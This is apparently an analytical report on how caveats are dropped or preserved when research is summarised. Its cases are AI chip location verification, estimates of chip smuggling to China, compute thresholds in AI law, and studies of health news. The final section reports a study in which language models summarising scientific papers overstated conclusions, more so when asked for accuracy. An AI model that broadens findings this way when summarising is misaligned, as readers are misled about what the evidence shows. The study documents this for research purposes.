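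Researchers can also narrow the estimate by working out the most likely position from how internet traffic usually behaves, instead of drawing the largest possible circles. IAPS reports that recent methods of this sort have brought the median error below 10 km where servers are plentiful and well placed. But a median is a poor guide to the worst cases, and the estimate assumes that nobody is interfering with the traffic. "Within 50 miles" may well be fair for a cooperative owner in a region full of servers, but it is much too strong a claim for a smuggler. A network dense enough to justify it near every data centre would need many more than the several dozen servers in the IAPS cost estimate.

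The Fund did not need so exact a figure. The paper gives the distance from Seoul to the Chinese city of Qingdao as about 600 km, so a chip that answers a server in Seoul in under 6 milliseconds cannot be in Qingdao. The check needs close to the Fund's precision only where a border is very near. The Polish city of Gdańsk, for example, is about 100 km from Kaliningrad, in Russia, which leaves a round trip of 1 millisecond. For most places, the "general country-level location" described in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* is more accurate and is enough for the purpose.

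### From "readily available" to "proven"

In May 2025, while preparing his bill, Representative Foster told Reuters that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's products. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. This goes a little further than IAPS, which had written that the security modules in Nvidia's and AMD's chips could "likely" support the feature after a firmware update. Still, Foster's claim was about components, and a chip may have the components to answer a server before anyone has set up the servers or written the software.

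Other outlets repeated the claim with small changes. The Decoder's *Lawmakers in the US support mandatory tracking of AI chip exports* softened it, reporting that the technology exists "in many cases" and is "sometimes" built into Nvidia's chips. PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs* specified that Foster was referring to tracking, even if the means of disabling chips did not yet exist. Journalists therefore did not steadily inflate the claim, and some were more careful than Foster. Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), and its sponsors again said the necessary technology existed.

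The largest jump came in advocacy. CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* has a heading that reads "Location Verification Is Proven Technology", and a line below it calls ping-based checks "secure and widely deployed". The Fund's two pages offer real evidence for a smaller claim. Working prototypes run on Nvidia's H100 chips, which is good evidence that engineers can build the software. The Fund also quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based checks are "technically feasible to develop", a phrase people use for something that does not exist yet. AI chips already send their owners data about temperature and power use, so one more measurement should be easy to add. None of this evidence shows whether an owner could falsify the result.

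CAIS Action Fund also notes that similar technologies, from GPS to measurements of network delay, have been in operation for decades. But IAPS rejected GPS because people can fake its signals so cheaply. Decades of use by people who want to know where they are are little evidence that GPS can locate people who want to hide.

The word "secure" has a similar problem. When the Fund defends the security of location checks, it mostly means that outsiders could not use them to spy on a chip's owner, read the owner's data or switch the chip off. (The Fund also wrongly claims that the bill forbids kill switches.) IAPS is mainly concerned that the owner could cheat the checks, which may be easy even in a system that protects the owner's privacy well.

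| Document | Feasibility | Precision | Owners who try to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS, full paper | Feasible and cheap, with questions to settle first | About 10 to 1,000 km | Capable ones could probably get round it |
| IAPS, executive summary | "Feasible and relatively cheap" | Much less precise than GPS | Harder to fool than GPS |
| IAPS, web page | "Feasible and relatively cheap" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
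| CAIS Action Fund, answers to critics | Prototypes exist, and Nvidia concedes feasibility | Within about 50 miles | Companies would report tampering |
| CAIS Action Fund, case for the bill | "Proven technology" | Not mentioned | "Secure" |

The Fund did keep one important condition, which is that a server cannot ping a chip in a data centre with no connection to outside networks. It explains on both pages that the bill would let the owners of such facilities use on-site audits instead.

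Other supporters used weaker wording. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026), a former Heritage Foundation analyst, called delay-based checks "one of the most promising solutions" and mentioned the H100 demonstration, which is about as much as the evidence allowed. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) uses the word "existing" for the technology in its subtitle. GeoComply sells location checks, so it has a commercial interest in the claim. The best short version is probably in AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, which takes only a sentence to grant that the check may be impossible to make fully secure. It keeps the case for the bill intact by arguing that an early sign of suspicious activity would still help investigators.

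### "New, untested, and potentially infeasible"

The Semiconductor Industry Association wrote this about the bill's tracking mandates in March 2026. By then, its member Nvidia had announced software that could indicate which country a chip was in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

"New" was fair. "Untested" was defensible if the association meant that nobody had tested the technology on a large scale against smugglers, but it was out of date as a description of the technology in general. "Potentially infeasible" is the hardest to defend, even with its hedge, because the bill would also accept facility inspections and company attestations, and nobody doubts that an inspector can visit a data centre and count the chips.

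In an earlier letter, several trade associations had set a more specific test, that someone should validate the technology "at a global deployment scale" before the law took effect. The CAIS Action Fund, which regards calls for further study as a delaying tactic, objected that the industry was opposing deployment and then citing the lack of it. The objection is logically sound, although a trial in a few countries would have been a reasonable compromise.

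Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, made the opposite mistake from the Fund's. He wrote two weeks after the bill's introduction that tracking was "simply not feasible at scale", but he was describing real-time tracking, possibly with GPS components or beacons in the chips, which is far more demanding than occasionally checking that a chip is not in China. He also argued that people could easily route pings through other networks or disable them. A detour adds delay, so by itself it cannot make a distant chip look close, and IAPS would treat a chip that stops answering as a reason to investigate. Hoefer's argument that a location means little without context is stronger. The ping would be the same whether a processor in Singapore was serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

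On 17 November 2026, Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a column by a former congressman, quoted the association's phrase against the bill. The quotation was accurate and kept the word "potentially", but the column didn't mention that it was eight months old. Readers need that date to judge a claim about whether a technology is ready, and this claim was out of date because Nvidia had since released its location software to customers. The column also applied the phrase to the bill's "chip-security mechanisms" as a whole, which would include the audits.

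### What Nvidia built

In December 2025, news broke that Nvidia had developed location software and had been demonstrating it privately. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, customers could choose to install the software, which would measure communication delays to servers run by Nvidia, much as IAPS had proposed. It would come first to Blackwell, the newest generation of chips, which has stronger features for proving a chip's identity and condition to an outside party. Nvidia was looking into supporting two older generations.

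Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported that the product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available for free in May 2026. It is mainly a tool for managing data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

By early November, Nvidia required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to be official partners, who get preferential access to its chips. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, adds that the software did not by default share a chip's location with Nvidia or the American government. With that default, the software helps honest owners manage their chips but does little to stop smugglers, who already know where theirs are.

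On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use the software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes the company's aim as helping to combat "possible smuggling and diversion". According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia would be able to verify the hardware's identity and location during inspections by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that enforces export controls. The software already covered more than 100,000 processors. Nvidia also planned to visit customers' sites, but had not disclosed any penalties for companies that failed to comply.

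In its summary of the story, TechRadar wrote that Nvidia "mandates hardware installation", but Fleet Intelligence is software. The mistake matters because the main attraction of the IAPS proposal was that it would probably need no new hardware.

Coverage of 100,000 processors is strong evidence that checking chip locations with software is feasible on a large scale. It is much weaker evidence about smuggling, because these processors belong to customers who agreed to install the software or had a business reason to. The figure excludes any chip diverted to a shell company's warehouse before the software is installed.

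### The CSET study

In September 2026, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a comparison of ways to verify where AI chips are. They judged ping-based checks and physical inspections to be the best methods, and a cost-benefit analysis favoured the pings. But according to CSET's summary, they recommended combining a ping-based system with a small number of physical inspections.

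The inspections make up for a weakness of the software. An inspector can compare the number of chips in a building with the number responding from it, and can check for tampering. If owners know that an inspector may come, cheating becomes riskier even where it is technically possible. IAPS had reached a similar view about smugglers who fear being caught.

Two months later, *MIT Technology Review* used the study in an article about Foster's private talks with Nvidia. Infobae, summarizing that article in Spanish, reported that ping-based checks are the hardest of the bill's options to evade and that CSET found them to be the cheapest as well. This summary leaves out the inspections and the distinction between a cheap method and a cost-effective one, which gives more benefit for each dollar. CSET's full report may support both descriptions, but a legislator who read only Infobae's summary might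 reasonably ask why anyone should pay for inspectors.

Engineers are also trying approaches that do not depend on distance from a server. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes one in which neighbouring systems keep confirming one another's presence, so a smuggler would have to move them all together. This confirms that the machines are still together, but not where they are. The magazine concludes that no single approach works best everywhere, which fits CSET's combination better than "proven technology".

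### What the bill would require

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the bill would make the Commerce Department require location verification for advanced AI chips and study further safeguards, and would oblige manufacturers to share credible information about diverted chips. By November, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act and two other chip export measures, although the Trump administration had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

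In early December, Senator Tim Scott became the last of the leaders whose approval the three measures needed to be included in the final defence package. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* cites people familiar with the negotiations as saying that the measures had changed little. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act had good prospects, but it was not yet law on 4 December.

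Eastland describes the requirement as "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which could include audits. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report from the same week, mentions only chipmakers tracking the location of their processors. That wording makes the bill appear to depend on ping-based technology, but the actual text would let the Commerce Department rely on inspections wherever pings proved too easy to fool.

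### Which caveats still apply?

The doubts about readiness are out of date because Nvidia has shown that engineers can build a delay-based check in software and that it can run on a large number of chips in ordinary data centres. Nvidia has also answered one of IAPS's open questions for its own customers by operating the servers itself, though this puts a company that profits from selling chips in charge of finding out where they went. Anyone who now cites the 2024 paper as evidence that the technology is unbuilt, or the March 2026 letter as evidence that it is infeasible, is relying on an outdated caveat.

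The caveat about capable adversaries still applies. It never depended on whether anyone had built the system, so results from a hundred thousand cooperative chips do not weaken it. Weakening it would require someone with physical access to the chip and money to spend to try hard to cheat, and to publish how often the attempt succeeded. Until then, "proven" is accurate only for showing where a cooperative owner's chips are. The limits on precision also still apply because they come from the speed of light and the placement of servers, though they matter little where the nearest restricted country is far away.

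The most important limit of location verification may be its scope. IAPS's later report, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, treats a chip's location as one of three things to verify, along with who has access to the chip and what they use it for. The Standard notes that some Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres abroad instead of buying chips. A chip rented this way would pass every location check because it is in Malaysia or Singapore, where its owner says it is. A separate bill would give the Commerce Department authority over these rentals.

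## What happens to a range or a threshold when only one number is quoted?

The case for checking where chips are depends partly on how many go missing, which nobody knows. The best-known estimate for 2024 ranged from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand, but the middle value, 140,000, now often appears on its own. Some arguments that use it hold across the whole range, while others fail near the bottom. A later estimate of 660,000 looks nearly five times as large, mainly because it covers a longer period and counts in a different unit. Laws that regulate AI models by the computing power used to train them also depend on a single number, but European law preserves the caveat by letting companies contest the result.

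### How CNAS arrived at 140,000

No one publishes a count of smuggled chips, so Grunewald and Fist (2025), in the CNAS working paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, worked from news investigations and advertisements on Chinese websites. Their probabilistic model uses a range for each unknown quantity instead of a single value. A computer picks a random value from each range, combines the values into one possible total, and repeats this many times. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the answer is, and half of the totals are above the median.

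In the model's main smuggling route, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in other countries and pass them to vendors in China. The yearly total is

vendors × chips sold per vendor per month × 12

*The Wall Street Journal* had reported about 70 Chinese vendors of banned Nvidia chips and verified 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist found a similar number in their own search. They allowed for 38 to 150, because some vendors might have no real stock or run several online shops, while others might not advertise. For sales per vendor, they allowed for 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The lowest values together give

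38 × 17 × 12 = 7,752

and the highest give

150 × 1,000 × 12 = 1,800,000

These extremes rarely occur together, so the published range is narrower. Middle values of 75 vendors selling 130 chips a month each give 117,000 chips a year, which is near the published median. The number of vendors varies by a factor of four and sales per vendor by a factor of almost 60, so most of the uncertainty in this method comes from sales per vendor.

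The evidence on sales is also thin. From news reports, Grunewald and Fist calculated an average of about 200 chips per vendor per year, which is the bottom of their range. At that rate, 70 vendors would sell only 14,000 chips a year. The rest of the range is higher because reporters had described single sales of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because the most professional smugglers may have escaped notice. These judgements are sensible, but the median depends heavily on them.

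In the other route, real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia order chips in bulk and send some of them on to China. The model assumes one to ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 per cent of them. Grunewald and Fist gave a 75 per cent chance that smugglers relied mainly on shell companies, a 20 per cent chance that they used both routes, and a 5 per cent chance that this account was wrong.

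The researchers told readers to treat the result as an extrapolation from known cases, not a total of confirmed ones, and offered it to help officials set priorities until better data exists. In an appendix, they said they had focused on how smuggling could succeed rather than how it could fail, and so had probably underestimated its difficulty. The estimate may therefore be too high, but this caveat is missing from the executive summary. The estimate's history is another reason for caution. In October 2023, the same researchers had put the median for 2024 at 12,500 chips, assuming a concerted smuggling effort, and new reporting later led them to raise it elevenfold.

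Even Grunewald and Fist overstate their finding at one point, writing that the evidence "strongly suggests" smuggling of "at least 100,000" chips. Later, they say only that a total above 100,000 is more likely than not, which is the much weaker claim that their model supports.

### What CNAS and the Action Fund kept

In its press release, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025), CNAS kept the range, the median and the fact that they came from a model, but left out the warning that the estimate is not a total of confirmed cases. The release also repeats the executive summary's line about six news outlets whose evidence came to "tens to hundreds of thousands of chips". Without the warning, a reader could easily think that journalists had documented that many. The three large sales mentioned above add up to 9,200 chips, close to the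 bottom of the range. If the true total were that low, reporters would already have found much of the trade, which is unlikely but possible.

CNAS (2025) also posted the executive summary as a web page, with one condition changed. According to the paper, smuggled chips could account for 1 to 40 per cent of the computing power that China acquired in 2024 for training AI, with a median of 10 per cent, if the true number of chips is "within this distribution". The web page instead has "close to the median", which does not fit the range, because a number close to the median should give a share near 10 per cent, not 1 or 40. However, the new condition is a better fit for the word "significant", which both versions use to describe the share, because 1 per cent would hardly be significant.

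The CAIS Action Fund's page answering critics of the Chip Security Act drops the range for the number of chips. It says that an "estimated 140,000 chips", worth $5 billion to $7 billion, reached China in 2024. Readers can tell from "estimated" that the figure isn't a count. But the page gives a range only for the value, and that range reflects only the price per chip, about $36,000 to $50,000. A reader could mistake it for the whole uncertainty. At the same prices, 10,000 chips would be worth $360 million to $500 million, and 300,000 would be worth $11 billion to $15 billion.

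The Fund would have lost little by giving the full range. Grunewald and Fist recommend location verification partly because it would show how much smuggling there is, so the uncertainty reflected in the wide range is an argument for the bill.

### Which conclusions hold across the range?

CNAS's "several hundred thousand" is too vague to use in a calculation. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a later study by a research organisation that tracks AI trends, gives the CNAS model's 90 per cent interval as 20,000 to 800,000 chips. This means that, according to the model, there is a nine in ten chance that the true number is in that range. The table uses CNAS's low figure and Epoch's high one.

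| | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | 10,000 | 140,000 | 800,000 |
| Multiple of the low figure | 1 | 14 | 80 |
| Value at $36,000 to $50,000 each | $0.4–0.5 billion | $5–7 billion | $29–40 billion |
| 2,100 chips as a share of the total | 21% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The last row tests one of the paper's own arguments. The White House had asked Congress to raise the budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from $191 million to $313 million. Grunewald and Fist calculate that the increase would pay for itself if it led to fines on 2,100 smuggled chips a year, which they describe as less than 2 per cent of the estimated total. At the low end of the range, however, the bureau would have to fine the smugglers of one chip in five. The paper has a better argument for the same conclusion that doesn't use the estimate. Several documented cases could each have brought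 a penalty of more than $200 million, so one such penalty a year would cover the increase.

Other conclusions hold at all three values. One is that chip smuggling exists. David Peters, the official in charge of export enforcement, told Congress in February 2026, "Simply put, yes, there is chip smuggling, it is going on," according to Mangalorean.com's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*. Smugglers also have more money than the enforcers. Grunewald and Fist put the profits from just three reported cases at $140 million, compared with $55 million a year for the bureau's enforcement work. A wider range also strengthens the case for collecting better information.

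The claim that smuggling seriously undermines export controls is less secure. It is true if smuggled chips supplied 40 per cent of China's new training capacity, but if they supplied only 1 per cent, the controls were working rather well. Grunewald and Fist wrote that smuggling had "likely" reached a harmful scale, which fairly describes their results, but someone who quotes 140,000 as a fact has no reason to keep the "likely".

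The range also matters when deciding whether smuggling or legal sales are the bigger concern. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The 2024 smuggling estimate is about 1 per cent of that number at the low end, 16 per cent at the median and 91 per cent at the high end. The comparison is rough because the periods and types of chip differ, and it is unclear how many of the approved chips were shipped. Still, the median alone would make smuggling look like clearly the smaller problem, and the range does not support that much confidence.

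### Why 660,000 is not five times 140,000

In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had taken chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch counts the older A100 as about a third of an H100 and the newer B200 as about two and a half.

Epoch estimated the total in two ways and combined the results. For the first, it added up the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered that figure to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. For the second, it multiplied the number of vendors by sales per vendor, much as CNAS had done.

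The largest unknown is how much smuggling comes to light. Suppose that 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases really reached China. If those cases make up 80 per cent of all smuggling, the total is

150,000 ÷ 0.8 = 187,500

and if they make up 10 per cent, it is

150,000 ÷ 0.1 = 1,500,000

Epoch treats both rates as plausible and says the evidence cannot settle the matter. It chose a middle value of 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The report is inconsistent about the range, since a footnote puts the top at 60 per cent instead of 80.

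CNAS's figure of 140,000 counted chips smuggled in a single year, while Epoch's figure of 660,000 measured computing power accumulated through 2025. Epoch also converted both estimates to the same units and years. A legislator who heard only 140,000 in 2025 and 660,000 in 2026 might conclude that smuggling had risen sharply, or that CNAS had been badly wrong.

| Median and 90% interval | CNAS | Epoch |
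|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, chips | No estimate | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| 2025, H100-equivalents | No estimate | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

For 2024, Epoch's median is about 25% higher than CNAS's in number of chips and about 50% higher in computing power. The gap is larger in computing power because Epoch assumes that more of the chips were recent models. Epoch's interval falls entirely within CNAS's, but this agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because Epoch borrowed part of its vendor model from CNAS.

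Even the growth in smuggling depends on the unit. By Epoch's median estimates, the number of smuggled chips rose by two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, while their computing power tripled as smugglers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The number of chips is more relevant to debates about customs inspections, while computing power is more relevant to what Chinese companies can do with the chips.

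### How others quoted the estimates

The unit can disappear along with the range. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (July 2026) gave CNAS's estimate as 140,000 chips, with no range. It then reported an assumption by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that smugglers would take 4 per cent of planned American production in 2026, or 276,000 chips. A reader comparing the two numbers would think smuggling was about to double. But the institute estimated production at 6.89 million "B300-equivalent" chips, as Feith (2026) reported to the Senate in *AI and the American Dream*, and 4 per cent of that is 276,000. Expansión's second figure is therefore almost certainly in units of the B300, a top Blackwell chip, which implies that smuggled computing power would far more than double.

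David Feith, a former State Department official, gave that testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026, in support of tighter export controls and the Chip Security Act. He gave Epoch's low figure, high figure, median, unit and period in one sentence, when he could have quoted only the high figure of 1.6 million. He omitted only the 90 per cent confidence level, so a senator might have taken 290,000 and 1.6 million as firm limits, although under Epoch's model there is a one in ten chance that the true figure lies outside them.

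Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* kept half of the range. It reported Epoch's finding as "around a third (and possibly most of)" China's AI computing power. Readers can work out the missing low end from Epoch's other figures. If almost 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would equal about a quarter of what China obtained legally or made itself, those other sources provided roughly 1.2 million. The smuggled share of the total is then

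S ÷ (S + 1,200,000)

where S is the smuggled amount in H100-equivalents. That gives 35 per cent at Epoch's median and 57 per cent at the top of its interval, in line with what Tom's Hardware wrote, but only 19 per cent at the bottom. "Between a fifth and more than half" would have been just as short.

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party avoided the problem in its April 2026 report, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, by listing six sets of arrests or criminal charges instead of estimating total smuggling. Readers can check such a list against court records, but it omits undetected smuggling, and its individual figures can still need caveats. The largest case on the list concerns the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion in servers to China. According to Epoch AI, the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China, though other passages suggest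 that at least half of the total arrived.

| Document | Main figure | Range | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, press release | About 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | Warning that this is not a total of confirmed cases |
| CAIS Action Fund | 140,000 chips | For the value only | Range for the number of chips, and the model |
| Expansión | 140,000 chips | None | Range, the model, and the unit of a second figure |
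| Feith | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Confidence level |
| Tom's Hardware | A third of China's AI computing power | "Possibly most" | Low end |
| House Select Committee on the CCP | No total | None | Undetected smuggling |

Feith was arguing for a policy and still preserved more than either news outlet did, so the table does not support the idea that advocates drop ranges and neutral writers keep them.

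### Thresholds for training compute

A law often needs a single number, because a company has to know whether a rule applies to it. Several AI laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend this measure as a first filter because developers can measure it early, outsiders can verify it, and models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. But they call it an imperfect proxy for risk. They want a threshold to trigger notification and closer examination, and they advise against using it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take.

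The European Union's AI Act includes this condition in its procedure. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The model is then classified as having systemic risk, which brings extra duties. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model, exceptionally, does not pose such risks. The Commission can accept or reject those arguments. It can also classify a model as having systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold.

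A short summary of the EU AI Act's threshold can easily omit the provisions that qualify it. Writing that the Act "classifies models above 10^25 operations as systemic risks" leaves out a provider's right to object, and writing that the extra duties apply "only" above that line leaves out the Commission's power to designate smaller models. These omissions don't change the law, though, and a provider's lawyers will read the Act itself. A lost range is harder to recover, because someone who hears only "140,000 chips" has no legal right to demand the rest of the distribution.

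The protection is limited because the provider has to make the case for an exception. Until someone shows otherwise, the Act treats the number as correct.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, as does New York's RAISE Act. The California law gives individual developers no comparable way to argue that their models are harmless, but it keeps the caveat in other forms. It reserves the heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million and has a state department review the definitions every year from 2027.

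The European threshold is a tenth of the American one. Both can be reasonable as filters, because a lower threshold makes regulators examine more harmless models but lets fewer risky ones through unexamined. If training compute measured danger directly, at least one of the thresholds would have to be badly wrong.

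## What have studies of summaries and news coverage measured?

No one seems to have systematically measured how often summaries and news stories drop the caveats of AI governance research. The chip papers show how a caveat can disappear, but a few cases that became political arguments cannot show how often it happens. The nearest measurements come from health research, where press offices issue enough releases to count and each release can be compared with a published paper. Much of the exaggeration in health news was already in the press releases. Other researchers have tested how language models summarise papers and how people pass on information about a risk. The best-studied case involving a document that members of Congress could use is the American intelligence estimate on Iraq of October 2002.

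### Press releases and health news

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases and 668 news stories about health-related studies with the original papers. Twenty leading British universities had issued the press releases in 2011. The study looked for three kinds of exaggeration relative to the papers: giving more direct advice, presenting a correlation as a cause, and applying a result from animals or cells to people.

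The team ranked the wording of causal claims on a seven-point scale. "Drinking wine might increase cancer risk" is weaker than "can increase", which is weaker than "increases", so even dropping "might" changes the ranking. They coded about a quarter of the material twice, with 91 per cent agreement.

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it, if the release did | News stories that had it, if the release did not |
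|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger causal claim | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or cell result applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The paper's summary also gives the causal result as an odds ratio of 20, which is easy to misread as "20 times as likely." Exaggerated causal claims were about 4.5 times as common in the news when the press release exaggerated (81% versus 18%). The odds ratio is larger because odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't. The odds were 81 to 19, or about 4.3, when the press release exaggerated and 18 to 82, or about 0.22, when it didn't. Dividing the first by the second gives roughly 20.

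The link between exaggeration in press releases and exaggeration in news is a correlation. A press officer and a journalist could each exaggerate the same tempting result independently. Sumner and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because other research suggests that press releases are the main source of science news. Scientists usually help draft the releases and approve them, so the team holds the scientists mostly responsible.

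The team did not judge whether the stronger claims were justified, so the third of press releases that made them were not necessarily wrong. Some papers may have been too cautious. Others probably exaggerated, and a press release that faithfully repeated the exaggeration would pass the test.

Press officers may exaggerate because they expect it to win coverage. In this sample, 57 per cent of the releases with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one news story, compared with 50 per cent of the others. The gaps for advice and animal research were also about seven points, and none of the three was statistically significant. A real advantage is still possible, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for causal claims ran from a 9-point advantage for the plainer releases to a 22-point advantage for the exaggerated ones.

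### Adding the caveat on purpose

*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) tested whether changing a press release would change the news coverage. Nine British press offices sent the researchers drafts of 312 releases, and the researchers randomly chose which edits to suggest for each. One edit matched the headline and main claims to the evidence, for instance by adding "may" to a claim based on a correlation. The other inserted a statement about causality. For an observational study, this was a caveat explaining that the study could not show, for example, that drinking wine caused cancer. Some releases got both edits, and a control group got only a trivial wording change. The press offices could refuse any suggestion. The researchers then coded 2,257 news items without knowing which edits they had suggested for each release.

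The safest comparison is between the groups as they were randomly assigned, whether or not the press offices accepted the edits. In that comparison, 15 per cent of news stories included a statement about causality when the researchers had suggested one and 10 per cent when they had not, a difference that chance could explain.

The researchers also compared stories by whether the published release actually included a statement about causality. When it did, 20 per cent of the stories included one too, compared with fewer than 1 per cent when it did not. This comparison ignores the random groups, so the releases with caveats may have differed in other ways. Still, the caveats in the news probably came from the releases, since journalists almost never added their own.

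The random comparison could hardly have detected an effect of that size. Press offices turned down about four in ten of the suggested statements, and many had written similar ones unprompted. About 40 per cent of the releases in the caveat groups ended up with a statement, compared with 17 per cent of the rest. If a fifth of stories carry a statement over, the expected difference between the groups is

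(0.40 − 0.17) × 0.20 = 0.046

or just under five percentage points, which is about what the trial found. The lack of a significant result is therefore poor evidence that caveats make no difference. But even on the more favourable comparison, four stories in five left the caveat out.

Editing the claim itself had a small but statistically significant effect on headlines. With the edit, 56 per cent of news headlines matched the strength of the evidence, compared with 52 per cent without it. For the main claims in the text, the figures were 62 and 60 per cent, not a significant difference.

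Caution did not appear to reduce coverage. Journalists covered 53 per cent of the releases for which the researchers had suggested a statement about causality and 56 per cent of the others, again not a significant difference. Among the published releases, they covered 66 per cent of those with such a statement and 52 per cent of those without. That may only be because press offices take more care with studies they expect to attract attention.

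Press offices were already becoming more cautious. In 2014 and 2015, fewer than 10 per cent of their releases about observational studies included a caveat about cause and effect, compared with more than 30 per cent of the drafts in the trial. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) also reported an improvement. The research may have encouraged the change, or the offices that volunteered for the trial may have been improving anyway.

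### Summaries by language models

Researchers, students and reporters increasingly ask language models to summarise papers. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested ten models on up to 200 abstracts and some of the models on 100 full papers, producing 4,900 summaries. They checked whether each summary broadened the original's conclusions by extending a result about particular patients to patients in general, changing a finding from the past tense to the present, or turning a finding into a recommendation.

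Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The table gives the number of additional broad conclusions in each model's 100 summaries, first after a plain request and then after one that included "do not introduce any inaccuracies".

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
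| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |

The request for accuracy backfired in five of these six models. The researchers do not know why, and they tried only one wording of the request. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, did help. At the lowest temperature, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76 per cent lower than at a more typical one.

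Peters and Chin-Yee write in their abstract that newer models "tended to perform worse". This is true on average, but ChatGPT-4.5 added 21 broad conclusions after a plain request, fewer than the older GPT-4 Turbo. They mention this exception in the discussion but not in the conclusion.

The rates combine serious changes with trivial ones. In one abstract, researchers found that a procedure for patients at risk of losing a limb was safe and "could be performed successfully". DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment". A procedure can be performed successfully and still do patients little good, so this change resembles the jump from "feasible" to "proven" in the chip debate. In another summary, DeepSeek changed "was associated" to "is associated", which counts as a broader claim but would mislead few readers.

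The method can also miss the loss of an important caveat. The sentence "Researchers found that software could locate chips" would probably pass because it is in the past tense and contains no recommendation, even if the original finding did not apply to owners who cheat.

For the full papers, Peters and Chin-Yee compared three models' summaries with summaries of the same papers that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models. As with the press releases, the odds ratio is larger than the ratio of the percentages. If 20 per cent of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, about 55 per cent of the models' would have. The experts were writing for other experts and had little reason to exaggerate, so a press officer or an advocate might draw broad conclusions more often.

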